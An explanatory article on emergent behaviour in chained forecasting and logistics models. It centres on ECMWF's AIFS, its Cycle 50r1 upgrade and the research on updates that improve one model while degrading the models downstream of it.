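# Emergent behaviour in stacked prediction systems for weather forecasting and logistics

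## Stacked prediction systems and what counts as emergent behaviour

A stacked prediction system, or stack, consists of two or more prediction or decision programs, with the output of one used as an input to another. Weather services, shipping lines and online retailers run stacks every day. The program that supplies an output is the upstream model and the program that receives it is the downstream model, so most programs in a long chain are both. Usually a separate team builds each program for one narrow task and tests it with a score suited to that task. The whole chain may still do things that no component does alone and that nobody specified, which is called emergent behaviour. Engineers use the term freely, although it has a disputed history.

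### From observations to a weather forecast

The weather chain begins with measurements from satellites, aircraft, balloons, buoys and ground stations. They cover the globe too unevenly to start a forecast by themselves. A weather centre therefore first computes an analysis, its best estimate of the atmosphere's present state, from the observations and a short earlier forecast. The textbook case of a single temperature shows the principle. Let the earlier forecast be $b$, with error variance $B$, and the measurement $y$, with error variance $R$. The analysis is the value of $x$ that minimises

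$$J(x) = \frac{(x-b)^2}{B} + \frac{(y-x)^2}{R}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = b + \frac{B}{B+R}\,(y-b).$$

If the forecast is 10 °C with a variance of 1 and the thermometer shows 13 °C with a variance of 4, the analysis is 10 + 3 × 1/5 = 10.6 °C. A weather centre solves this kind of problem for millions of values at once. Where measurements are scarce, the analysis stays close to the earlier forecast, so it always contains some of that forecast model's systematic errors.

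The analysis supplies the initial conditions for the next forecast. At ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, two forecasting systems start from the same analysis. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) steps physical equations forward in time. Scientists revise its equations and approximations and test each new version, called a cycle, rather than training it against a single score. The Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a neural network that learned from past weather. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and returns the state six hours after the later one. The network then uses that output as input for the next step. Forty steps produce a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes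 on one graphics processor.

Training minimises a weighted mean-squared error, which is the squared difference between predicted and actual values, averaged over the grid, with a weight for each variable. The weights matter to downstream users, such as flood forecasters who rely on the predicted rainfall, but those users don't set them. In AIFS 1.1, which ECMWF released in August 2025, an error in the temperature two metres above the ground had a weight of 1 and an error in total precipitation had a weight of 0.025, after the developers had rescaled each variable by its usual spread.

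The past weather comes mostly from a reanalysis, in which a centre recomputes decades of analyses with one fixed system. The main one is ECMWF's ERA5. Moldovan and colleagues trained the AIFS on ERA5 for 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it (trained it further, for a shorter time) on the operational analyses of 2016 to 2022. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) point out in *Farewell to the external AI models* that ERA5 is based on the 2016 IFS cycle. The AI model therefore depends on the physics model both for its training data and for the initial conditions of every run.

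Statistical correction follows the forecast. ECMWF's ecPoint, for instance, sorts rainfall forecasts with decision trees and adjusts them according to how earlier forecasts of the same type turned out. It contains no physics of its own and depends entirely on the IFS's errors staying the same, so ECMWF (2026) recalibrates the trees with each new cycle and regards this as particularly important when the model's rainfall physics has changed. The corrected forecast then goes to a person or, often, another program. ECMWF warned users in its *Confirmation* (2026) of its latest upgrade that the changes had "the potential to critically impact your processing chains".

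### How far machine learning has entered the weather chain

Machine learning models now run operationally in the forecast step, alongside physics-based ones. AIFS Single, which issues one forecast per run, became operational on 25 February 2025, and AIFS ENS, which issues an ensemble of many possible forecasts, followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF slides, 2025). Both moved to version 2, which adds waves and snow cover, on 12 May 2026, the same day the IFS moved to Cycle 50r1 (ECMWF, 2026). *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports wave-height errors around 10% below those of the IFS. The upgrades shared a date because the new IFS analysis made the older AIFS's forecasts worse, so Chantry, Clare and colleagues retrained it, as described in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (2026).

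NOAA, the US federal ocean and weather agency, announced three AI-based systems on 17 December 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Launches First-Ever AI-Powered 'Ensemble' Forecast System*. AIGFS produces a single forecast and AIGEFS an ensemble. HGEFS combines the 31 members of the AI ensemble with the 31 of the older physics ensemble, as a National Weather Service official explained in WVTF's *NOAA and the AI frontier* (2026). NOAA reports that HGEFS outperforms both ensembles. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the agency built AIGFS by fine-tuning Google DeepMind's published GraphCast model with data that included NOAA's own analysis. GraphCast had been trained on ERA5, a European reanalysis, so AIGFS partly depends on ERA5 too, and errors in ERA5 could affect forecasts on both sides of the Atlantic. The German and Canadian weather services also run AI models in real time.

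The step from observations to analysis has changed much less. According to ECMWF, operational AI models still rely on classic methods for this step, although the British Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* describes trials of a Google model that takes in live observations directly. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that Daryl Kleist, of NOAA's modelling centre, attributed much of the AI models' gain in skill to their training on analysis data.

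People still make the final decisions. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in operations since June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's AI forecasts to some of the blends it uses to judge a storm's track and intensity. Its specialists choose which models to trust for a given storm, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). A blend is itself a downstream program, so AI forecasts are already inputs to further stacks.

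### From forecasts to a decision and back

The shipping chain starts with parallel forecasts of the weather, demand for goods and ship arrival times. These feed an optimiser, a program that picks the action, such as a route or an order quantity, with the best predicted result. A person accepts or changes the recommendation, and the forecasting programs later learn from records of the resulting voyages and sales. The weather chain also has a loop, since each short forecast goes into the next analysis, but its forecasts do not affect the weather, whereas an order for more stock does affect sales.

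The container line Hapag-Lloyd has published how its arrival forecasting models connect, and the fashion retailer Zalando has done the same for its optimiser. Hapag-Lloyd has to predict arrivals weeks ahead so that ports can reserve berths. *How Hapag-Lloyd improved schedule reliability with ML-powered vessel schedule predictions* (Voss and Hersberger) describes three models for separate parts of a voyage and a fourth that combines them. HKU SPACE's more technical version of the article, which has the same title, lists the inputs of each model, weather among them. Zalando's logistics arm, ZEOS, recommends orders to merchants. *Building a dynamic inventory optimisation system* (Presbitero, Syren and colleagues, 2025) describes the optimiser's data flows, and *Paper Announcement* (Presbitero, Syrén and colleagues, 2026) describes its mathematics.

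| Program | Receives | Aims at | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean model (Hapag-Lloyd) | Ship's speed, remaining distance, port congestion | Low average error in time | Time to the next port |
| Transit model | Distance, recent voyages, season, weather | Low average error in time | Sailing time between two ports |
| Berth model | Ship's size, planned load, the port's record | Low average error in time | Length of stay in port |
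| Combined model | The three predictions and the schedule | Low average error in time | Expected deviation from the schedule |
| Demand forecaster (Zalando) | Past sales, availability, prices, article data | A good fit to weekly demand | Range of likely demand for 12 weeks |
| Inventory optimiser | That range, delivery times, returns, stock, costs | Low cost in an unfavourable future | When and how much to order |
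| Merchant | The recommendation | Own judgement | An order, and later new sales records |

Hapag-Lloyd designed its system to train the three base models first and then train the combined model on their predictions, including any errors. The system discards a new version if its mean absolute error, the average size of its misses, exceeds a set limit. Voss and Hersberger report that this error is about 12% lower than with the earlier statistical method, though the figure comes from the operator itself.

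In one voyage from their timetable, a ship leaves Rotterdam at 03:00 on 5 August and should reach New York at 13:00 on 18 August. That allows 52 hours to sail to Hamburg, 24 hours in port there and 246 hours for the crossing, or 322 hours in all. If the Berth model predicts a stay in Hamburg that is 6 hours too short and the Transit model predicts a crossing that is 10 hours too short, the simple sum puts the ship's arrival in New York 16 hours too early. The combined model can correct this only if the same errors appeared often enough in its training.

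Hapag-Lloyd accepts this dependence partly because the split keeps predictions explainable. Staff can see, for example, that an unusually long stay in port caused a late arrival. MIT CTL, a logistics research centre, instead trained one neural network on entire voyages for another maritime company, arguing that models of single legs do not give a coherent view of the journey. Both arguments seem partly right, and choosing between the designs means weighing the ability to inspect each part against the ability to optimise the whole system together.

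Zalando's optimiser recommends an ordering policy to the merchant, who makes the final decision. It simulates thousands of possible twelve-week futures for each policy and adds up the costs of storage, handling, returns and lost sales. It then picks the policy with the lowest 75th percentile of cost, the level that costs stay below in three futures out of four. Suppose policy A costs 90 in 70% of futures and 200 in the rest, while policy B always costs 130. Policy A has the lower average, 123, but its 75th percentile is 200, so the optimiser picks B.

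Sales then feed back into the system as data. The *Supplementary Material* to the journal paper on this system defines demand as in-stock sales, so earlier orders help determine which weeks provide direct evidence of demand. Gouttes (2024) warned of a biased feedback loop in a related Zalando stack that sets prices.

### What "emergent" means

The best-known account of emergent behaviour in software is the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul's 2006 paper, *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*. Mogul argued that complex systems often surprise people in ways that are hard to predict from the behaviour of their components. He expected this to happen more as software became more interconnected and widely distributed, and he asked for tools to anticipate and diagnose it. A standard example is the synchronisation of routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Each router sends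 routine updates on its own timer, but small interactions can synchronise the timers until many routers send updates at once and clog the network.

Philosophers require more than surprise to call behaviour emergent. Weak emergence, a notion from Mark Bedau, covers behaviour that follows entirely from the parts and their interactions but that one can work out only by simulation. Strong emergence is the claim that the whole also affects its parts, in a way that may not be computable from them. A stack of programs gives no reason to believe in the strong kind, since an engineer with the same inputs and settings can in principle repeat every calculation. The weak kind is too broad to pick out the cases that need attention. The only known way to reach day ten of an AIFS forecast is to run all forty steps, so even an ordinary forecast would count as emergent.

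In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, argues that behaviour called emergent is probably just unexpected. In his view, whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on the theory used to explain it. Traffic jams look emergent until someone adds the rule that fast cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and have to brake. Better models even predict phantom jams, which are standing waves that form without an accident. Once people can explain a behaviour as a consequence of the parts, it becomes "resultant", so "emergent" describes only behaviour they cannot explain.

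This is convincing as philosophy, but it does not solve the engineer's problem, because the engineer has to act before the explanation exists. Rushby concedes that in complicated enough systems it may be useful to treat such failures as a separate category. He also shows how correct components can produce them. Engineers may verify that components A and B together have a property P, and that A and C together have a property Q. But A, B and C together may not have P, because C may disturb how A and B interact.

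The mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002, which is on his list of examples, roughly fits this form. A crew can keep clear of other aircraft by following either a controller or an automatic collision-avoidance system. That night the controller told one crew to descend while their automatic system instructed them to climb. They descended, and so did the other aircraft, following its own system's instructions. Failures can also come from a requirement that nobody thought to write down, sometimes because it makes no sense for any single part, as "avoid collisions" makes no sense for a brake alone.

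### Three questions for each case

Emergent behaviour can be defined as behaviour that no component shows alone and that nobody specified. People can check the first condition against test results and the second against design documents. This is an advantage over definitions based on surprise, which varies between observers, or on a lack of explanation, which can change over time.

One test of emergence is whether any component shows the behaviour alone, on the inputs for which its builders made and tested it. The test is limited to those inputs because nearly any model will misbehave on strange enough ones. If the Berth model underestimates stays in Hamburg on its own test data, that error explains an early prediction for New York without reference to the stack.

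Loss functions, the formulas that training minimises, make it harder to tell whether anyone specified a behaviour. A loss function defines the score but leaves open how a network improves it, so when a network lowers its error in a way that nobody asked for, its designers specified the score but not the behaviour.

Behaviour can still count as emergent if someone can explain it afterwards. Physicists have modelled phantom traffic jams, for example, but the jams are still worth avoiding. How fully people can explain a behaviour indicates how much of the ignorance Rushby describes has gone. The explanation can be partial, since engineers may be able to reproduce a fault at will before they know its mechanism.

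A simulated sales gain at Zalando is not emergent under this definition, because the team set out to produce it. Presbitero and colleagues tested their stack in simulation against merchants' past decisions on about two million articles. With forecasts of the whole range of demand and the 75th-percentile rule, the value of goods sold was 22.1% higher. The gain was 6.4% with the same rule and single-number forecasts, and 19.0% with the full range and average cost. They published no figure for single-number forecasts with average cost, so these results don't show what the percentile rule adds without the better forecasts. The test also assumed that merchants follow every recommendation. Still, the gain clearly comes from the combination, since forecasts affect sales only when they are used to order goods.

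As defined here, "emergent" does not imply intention or intelligence. Traffic jams form without a plan, and network routers can synchronise without any agreement to do so. The same is true of a chain of forecasting programs, even when its output looks purposeful to the person who receives it.

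## How improving one model can make the next one worse

Teams usually update the programs in a stack one at a time, and each team checks that its own program now scores better. Every update also changes the input to the programs downstream. If one of those then performs worse, the loss is emergent behaviour as defined above, because the new upstream model passes its tests, the downstream model still works on the inputs it was built for, and nobody intended the result. Computer scientists described the problem in the 2010s. ECMWF had this problem in 2026, when a more accurate analysis made its AI forecasts worse.

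### Entanglement

A programmer can replace one sorting routine with a faster one without breaking the rest of the software, because a specification fixes what the routine must return. Learned models rarely have such a specification. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, argues that people need machine learning exactly when they cannot write down the desired behaviour. The models in a stack therefore tend to become entangled (the paper's phrase is "Changing Anything Changes Everything"), so changing one alters how well another works.

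The single-temperature analysis described earlier shows how entanglement arises. There the forecast had an error variance of 1 and the thermometer one of 4, so the thermometer got a weight of 1/5 and the analysis had an error variance of 0.8. Suppose a new forecast model cuts its own error variance to 0.25. Nobody has touched the thermometer, but its best weight drops from 1/5 to 1/17. If the weather centre keeps the old weight, the error variance of the analysis becomes

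$$\left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^2 \times 0.25 + \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^2 \times 4 = 0.32.$$

That is better than 0.8 but worse than the new forecast alone, so the analysis step now adds error to the forecast it is meant to correct. The new weight would bring the figure down to about 0.235.

Improving one model harms the whole system when a later model has learned to compensate for its faults. Suppose Hapag-Lloyd's Berth model regularly predicts stays in Hamburg that are 6 hours too short. The combined model, trained on those predictions, learns to add 6 hours. If the Berth model's developers then fix the fault without retraining the combined model, the combined model will still add 6 hours, and the port will expect the ship 6 hours too late. Sculley and colleagues warned about silent corrections of this kind and described "correction cascades", in which each model corrects the one before it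 until improving any single model makes the whole system worse. ECMWF's regular recalibration of ecPoint guards against the same problem.

In an entangled stack, it can also be impossible to tell which model caused an error. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied an image-captioning system with three learned components. A detector lists and scores words for the objects and activities in a picture. A language model uses those words to write 500 likely captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had put the word into an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. The researchers concluded that they could not separate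 the three components' contributions to the error.

They then simulated better components by paying online workers to correct the components' outputs on 1,000 images. Before any correction, raters found 57.8% of captions satisfactory. Correcting the detected objects raised this to 69.1%, but correcting the detected activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. The language model often could not fit the right activity into a sensible sentence, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". In another case, the workers correctly removed "computer" from the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The caption got worse because the language model rated a bear with glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. Better reranking raised the satisfactory share to 73.6%, compared with 68.0% for all the detector corrections together, although the system's designers had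 expected the detector to be the component most worth fixing.

The workers' corrections went into an otherwise unchanged system, so the language model could not adapt to the better word list. Retraining would also fix the Hamburg fault. A team might reasonably conclude that it can update any component as long as every downstream team retrains afterwards.

### Self-defeating improvements

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make a downstream model worse. They treat a stack as a directed graph without loops, where each model is a point and an arrow runs from it to every model that takes its output as input. Each model has a fixed test set and a fixed test loss, a score where lower is better. Teams train the models separately, upstream ones first, and nothing learned while training a downstream model is used to adjust an upstream one.

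A self-defeating improvement is an update that makes a model better by its own test and makes at least one downstream model worse, even after all the downstream models have been retrained on the new output. Let $v$ be the old upstream model and $v'$ its replacement, and let $w$ be a downstream model and $w'$ its retrained version. With $\ell$ for the test loss, the update from $v$ to $v'$ is self-defeating if

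$$\ell_v(v') < \ell_v(v) \qquad \text{and yet} \qquad \ell_w(w') > \ell_w(w) \ \text{ for some downstream } w.$$

Wu and colleagues list practical obstacles to training the whole stack together for the final task. A cloud provider may own one of the models, two models may run on incompatible software, or one may need retraining every few hours and another only rarely. A popular upstream model may have hundreds of downstream users whose needs conflict. Some models, such as decision trees, provide no gradient, the slope that training follows to pass corrections back from one network to another. Several of these obstacles apply to ECMWF's stack, which includes ecPoint's decision trees and AI models from companies such as Google and Huawei.

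### Where the extra error comes from

To find out how an upstream gain can turn into a downstream loss, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Take one upstream model $v$ and one downstream model $w$, and define four levels of average loss:

- $L^*$ is the lowest loss that any program could reach with the original data.
- $L_v$ is the lowest loss that any program could reach with $v$'s output as its input.
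- $L_{v,H}$ is the lowest loss that a program of $w$'s own type, for example a linear one, could reach with that output.
- $L_w$ is the loss of $w$ as actually trained.

The avoidable error is then

$$L_w - L^* \;=\; \underbrace{(L_v - L^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(L_{v,H} - L_v)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(L_w - L_{v,H})}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

For a shipping line, the average misses at the four levels might be 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 hours. Of the 3.5 avoidable hours, 2 come from upstream error, 1 from approximation error and 0.5 from estimation error. If an upstream update increases the total, at least one of the three parts must have grown.

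Upstream error grows when the new output is less useful for the downstream task, however well it is used. One cause is that the two models are trained to minimise different losses. AIFS 1.1, for example, uses a loss weight of 1 for temperature near the ground and 0.025 for precipitation. If the loss included only those two variables and each started with a rescaled squared error of 1, the weighted loss would be 1.025. An update that cut the temperature error to 0.9 and doubled the precipitation error to 2 would lower the loss to 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The model would score about 7% better, but a flood forecaster who depends on its precipitation output would have an input with twice the squared error. Retraining the flood model might not recover the lost information.

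Upstream error can also grow when the upstream model improves on cases that don't matter downstream. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that becomes better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies dog breeds then receives little information about how the dogs differ.

Approximation error grows when the upstream model's new output contains what the downstream model needs, but in a form that a model of that type can't use. In Wu and colleagues' illustration, the upstream model places items on a plane and the downstream model divides the plane with a straight line. When the positions become more accurate, separating the items requires a curved boundary. The same problem can occur when the items lie on a line and the downstream model divides it at a single point. Say three items truly lie at 1, 2 and 3, and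 only the middle one belongs to class B. If an inaccurate upstream model places them at 1, 3 and 2 respectively, a dividing point at 2.5 separates class B from the rest. If a perfect upstream model places them at their true positions, no single dividing point can separate class B from the rest.

Estimation error grows when a good enough downstream model of the right type exists but training fails to find it, usually because there are too few examples. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a downstream model that can draw a curved boundary but has only six labelled examples to learn from. After the upstream model is updated, the best boundary is more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to find it.

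Each part of the error needs a different fix. More training data reduces estimation error, and a more flexible downstream model reduces approximation error, though that model may also need more data. Only a change upstream, or another source of the missing information, can reduce upstream error.

### When two upstream models depend on each other

Many downstream programs combine several forecasts, as Hapag-Lloyd's combined model and the hurricane blends do. For these programs, Wu and colleagues separate out a further part of the upstream error, which they call compatibility error. It arises because the best model to combine with a given upstream model depends on that upstream model's errors. If one of the two models is replaced, the other may no longer be a good match for the new one.

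Suppose two forecasts of the same temperature have errors $e$ and $-e$, each with variance 1. Separately both are mediocre, but their average is exact. Now a team replaces the first forecast with a better one, whose error has variance 0.5 and is independent of $e$. The old equal average has an error variance of (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.375. Retraining the combination gives the better forecast a weight of 2/3 and the other a weight of 1/3, the best possible weights that add up to one. The error variance is then

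$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times 0.5 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

One component is now twice as good by its own score, but the combined result is no longer exact, even though the combination has adapted as well as it can. Any improvement with independent errors would have made the result inexact, unless it made the component's forecast perfect.

Exact cancellation is rare, but the effect doesn't depend on it. For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the best weighted average has an error variance of

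$$\frac{ab\,(1-\rho^2)}{a+b-2\rho\sqrt{ab}}.$$

With $a = b = 1$ and a correlation of −0.5, the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.25. An independent replacement for one of the forecasts needs an error variance below 1/3 to improve the combination.

More often, the danger is that forecasts become too similar. Sculley and colleagues noted that combinations often work well because the component models make unrelated errors, so improving one component can make the combination worse if its remaining errors resemble those of the others. If two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 0.5, their best combination has an error variance of 1/3. If the developers of the weaker forecast improve it by copying the stronger one, both forecasts and their combination have an error variance of 0.5. This matters for weather forecasting because so many AI models learned from the ERA5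 reanalysis, and combining them can't average away an error they all learned from it.

### A test with depth estimates for cars

Wu and colleagues also built a real stack, of the kind a self-driving car might use. An upstream network compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two pictures. A fixed formula converts disparity into depth, which two downstream networks use to find cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. They trained the upstream network once to minimise depth error and once to minimise disparity error, and retrained the downstream networks each time. As expected, the network trained on disparity did better on the official test, which measured disparity error, scoring 1.21 against 1.28.

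The downstream scores are average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Wu and colleagues tested two detectors, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and also ran both with the true disparities.

| Downstream detector | Old depth model | Improved depth model | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
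| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on nearby ones only | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on nearby ones only | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got worse. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, which can be explained by the geometry. Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a larger depth error for distant objects. With a constant of 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels and a car 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. If the estimate is one pixel too low, the near car seems about a quarter of a metre too far away and the distant car about 7 metres. Training on depth therefore gives more weight to errors at distant points, while training on disparity counts these two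 errors equally. The improved network's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars in the data are fairly far away, so the update made the disparity estimates worse where most of the cars are.

That can't explain the fall for pedestrians, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the improved network was more accurate. Yet one detector lost almost seven points. The other stayed level on this measure but fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when the researchers scored positions as seen from above. The likely reason is that the training data included pedestrians at any distance. The improved network's output was noisier for distant pedestrians, which made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When Wu and colleagues checked this by removing distant pedestrians from the training data, the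 same upstream update helped both detectors, so the earlier loss must have come from approximation or estimation error downstream.

The repair was incomplete. Only Frustum PointNet ended up clearly better than before the changes. Point-RCNN scored 34.20 with the improved depth model and the restricted training data, about the same as its original 34.42, so a team using it would have done as well by reverting the update, with much less work.

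The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can occur in a realistic stack, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Wu and colleagues tested one pair of upstream models on one collection of driving scenes, and they chose a pair whose training losses they expected to affect downstream models. They also report single scores without the spread between repeated training runs, so the one-point drop for cars is weaker evidence than the seven-point drop for pedestrians. The column for true depth shows that much better depth estimates would help every detector a great deal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that upstream improvements often help downstream models, but a small gain on an average score can hide a loss on the cases that matter downstream.

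If retraining an upstream model can break the model below it, a team may prefer to leave a mediocre upstream model alone. Wang and Machida's *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining* compares two policies in a mathematical model of a two-program stack. One policy retrains either program as soon as it falls below its required standard. The other waits until the final output falls below its own standard. Neither policy was better under all conditions. The input values, such as 80 days before the upstream program needs retraining, were assumed, not measured.

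### A better analysis and worse AI forecasts

ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade to Cycle 50r1 of the IFS is the best-documented case in weather forecasting. It changed both the physics model and how ECMWF computes its analysis. *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025) describes a new ocean and sea-ice model, which for the first time passes the thickness of the ice and the depth of the snow on it to the atmospheric model. The atmospheric model now takes sea temperatures directly from the ocean model, and the two exchange more information while ECMWF computes the analysis. ECMWF also now uses measurements of temperature two metres above the ground from a full 12-hour window, instead of only the first six hours. The short forecasts that go into the analysis now fit those measurements about 3% better.

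The upgrade improved the physics forecasts in most respects and was a success by its developers' standards. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026), in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, report gains of 1–4% for surface variables measured against ground stations. Only the forecasts of temperature near the ground in the tropics got slightly worse.

The AI models start from the same analysis, so ECMWF tested in advance how the new analysis would affect them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues ran five of the models, without retraining them for the test, from a trial version of the 50r1 analysis between 21 January and 20 March 2026. They compared the results with runs of the same models from the operational analysis, which still came from Cycle 49r1. The five models were ECMWF's own AIFS 1.1, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, Nvidia's FourCastNet, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Microsoft Research's Aurora.

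The root-mean-squared error (RMSE) of the IFS forecasts fell. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1 got worse, GraphCast by the most. Clare and colleagues separately reported that errors in two-metre temperature rose by up to 20% for the first version of the AIFS. ECMWF (2026) called this an "unexpected adverse reaction" in its slides, since its scientists knew that the new analysis was more accurate.

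Averages over the northern hemisphere hid part of the damage. GraphCast's mean temperature error there hardly changed, but its six-day forecasts for about 1.5 kilometres above sea level became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and their RMSE rose in the same region. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice may be the cause. Pangu-Weather's forecasts showed no comparable regional shift.

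### Why the fine-tuned models suffered

Unlike Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, the three models that got worse had been fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses after their main training on ERA5. The analyses that a model receives in daily use differ systematically from ERA5. Fine-tuning improves forecasts by adapting the model to the particular biases of those analyses, but it also makes the model more dependent on them.

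An invented example shows how this could produce the pattern that ECMWF found. Suppose that for the same winter weather over a patch of sea ice, ERA5 has an air temperature of −20 °C, the older operational analyses have −18 °C and the new one has −22 °C. A model trained only on ERA5 starts 2 degrees away from its training data both before and after the upgrade, so the upgrade makes little difference to it. A model fine-tuned on the older analyses starts with no gap before the upgrade and a gap of 4 degrees after it. It loses the advantage of fine-tuning and may do worse than if it had never been fine-tuned.

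Ben Bouallègue and colleagues offer essentially this explanation, that a change of cycle partly undermines fine-tuning. The explanation is plausible, but five models are a small sample, and they differ in design as well as training. A stricter test would run one model, with and without fine-tuning, from both analyses.

Fine-tuning also can't fully explain the damage, because a fine-tuned model doesn't fail at every change. The data used to fine-tune AIFS 1.1 ended in January 2023, and Cycle 49r1 became operational in November 2024. AIFS 1.1 therefore ran every day on analyses from a cycle that wasn't in its training data, and it worked well enough to be an operational product. According to Chantry and colleagues, the new ocean and sea-ice models changed the biases of the analysis more than a typical upgrade does. The damage seems to have required both a model closely fitted to the old analyses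 and an unusually large change in the new ones.

### Retraining the AIFS

At this stage, the case resembled the Hamburg example because the input had improved but the downstream model was still adapted to the old input. It was not yet self-defeating in Wu and colleagues' sense, because nobody had retrained the downstream model. ECMWF was able to retrain the AIFS before the upgrade went live.

A new cycle has no history, so Chantry and colleagues had to rely on about five months of analyses from early prototypes of 50r1, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. They first tried ending training with a round of fine-tuning on the prototype data alone. Depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, the AIFS either fitted those few months too closely or failed to pick up the behaviour of the new analysis. Both failures are forms of estimation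 error, since a suitable network may well have existed but five months of data were not enough to find it. Mixing the prototype data with several years of operational analyses worked better, and ECMWF used that method for AIFS v2.

Outside groups could not copy this step exactly because the prototype analyses are not available to users, according to ECMWF's model card, *aifs ens 2.0*. But Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warn that other organisations that run and fine-tune models on ECMWF's analyses can expect similar effects.

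The starting analysis, the AIFS version and the scoring reference did not all change together, so judging the result requires keeping three comparisons separate.

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS v1 from 50r1 against AIFS v1 from 49r1 | Analysis only, with no retraining | Worse, with errors in two-metre temperature up to 20% larger |
| AIFS v2 against v1.1, both from 50r1 and scored against it | Version of the AIFS only | v2 better |
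| AIFS v2 from 50r1 against v1.1 from 49r1 | Analysis, version and reference | Mostly better in the first five days, but about 30% worse for two-metre temperature in the Arctic |

The comparison with both versions on 50r1 shows that retraining helped, although v2 contains other changes besides the new data. For users, though, the comparison that matters is between the stack before and after the upgrade. ECMWF's *Scorecard* makes this comparison for two forecasts a day from January to March 2026, at lead times of one to ten days, and shows more gains than losses. ECMWF deliberately accepted a small loss of average skill that comes with sharper, less smoothed forecast fields. It did not intend the large loss in the Arctic. There was also a smaller loss in the tropics, which Chantry and colleagues trace to the changed link between ocean and atmosphere.

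In the Arctic, the new snow on sea ice changes how temperature varies with height just above the surface, and AIFS v2 has not fully learned the new pattern. Clare and colleagues think this is probably because the training data contained too little of the Arctic winter. The prototype months were mostly in summer, and December was the only month of deep winter, while the scorecard covers January to March. If they are right, the remaining loss is again estimation error and should shrink as more 50r1 analyses accumulate. ECMWF plans to use these analyses for AIFS v3. Clare and colleagues describe the remaining effect as small, which fits poorly with a figure of 30%. The discrepancy may come from different ways of measuring the effect.

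### Scoring against a moving reference

Some of that 30% may be an effect of the scoring. ECMWF scored each version against the analysis it started from, so the reference changed along with the input. Suppose AIFS forecasts −25 °C for a point on the sea ice. If the old analysis gives −26 °C for the forecast time, the error is 1 degree. If the new analysis gives −28 °C, the same forecast has an error of 3 degrees. Measured against a thermometer there that reads −27 °C, the error would be 2 degrees in both cases.

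Comparing forecasts with observations avoids this problem. Chantry and colleagues report that the losses near the surface are less evident in that comparison. The ensemble version, AIFS ENS v2, still generally beats the new IFS there for two-metre temperature in the Arctic. However, sea ice has few thermometers, so observations are a weaker check in the region where the analysis changed most.

The changing reference is less of a reason to doubt that the unretrained models got worse. In that test, ECMWF scored surface variables against ground stations, which are the same under both cycles. The surface results varied more than those higher in the atmosphere but showed a similar pattern.

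It is therefore unclear whether AIFS v2 is a case of self-defeating improvement. The upstream analysis got better, ECMWF retrained the downstream model, and its Arctic temperature forecasts still scored worse. But Wu and colleagues' definition requires the same test and training method before and after, and ECMWF changed both. Most of the documented harm came from not retraining the downstream model, and disappeared once ECMWF did so. Only the Arctic temperatures come close to meeting the definition, and they may no longer do so once the AIFS has learned from a few more winters.

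### The end of the external models

ECMWF had run the four models from other organisations every day as an experiment, some since 2023, and published charts of their forecasts. It stopped doing this when Cycle 50r1 went live, and did not adapt the models.

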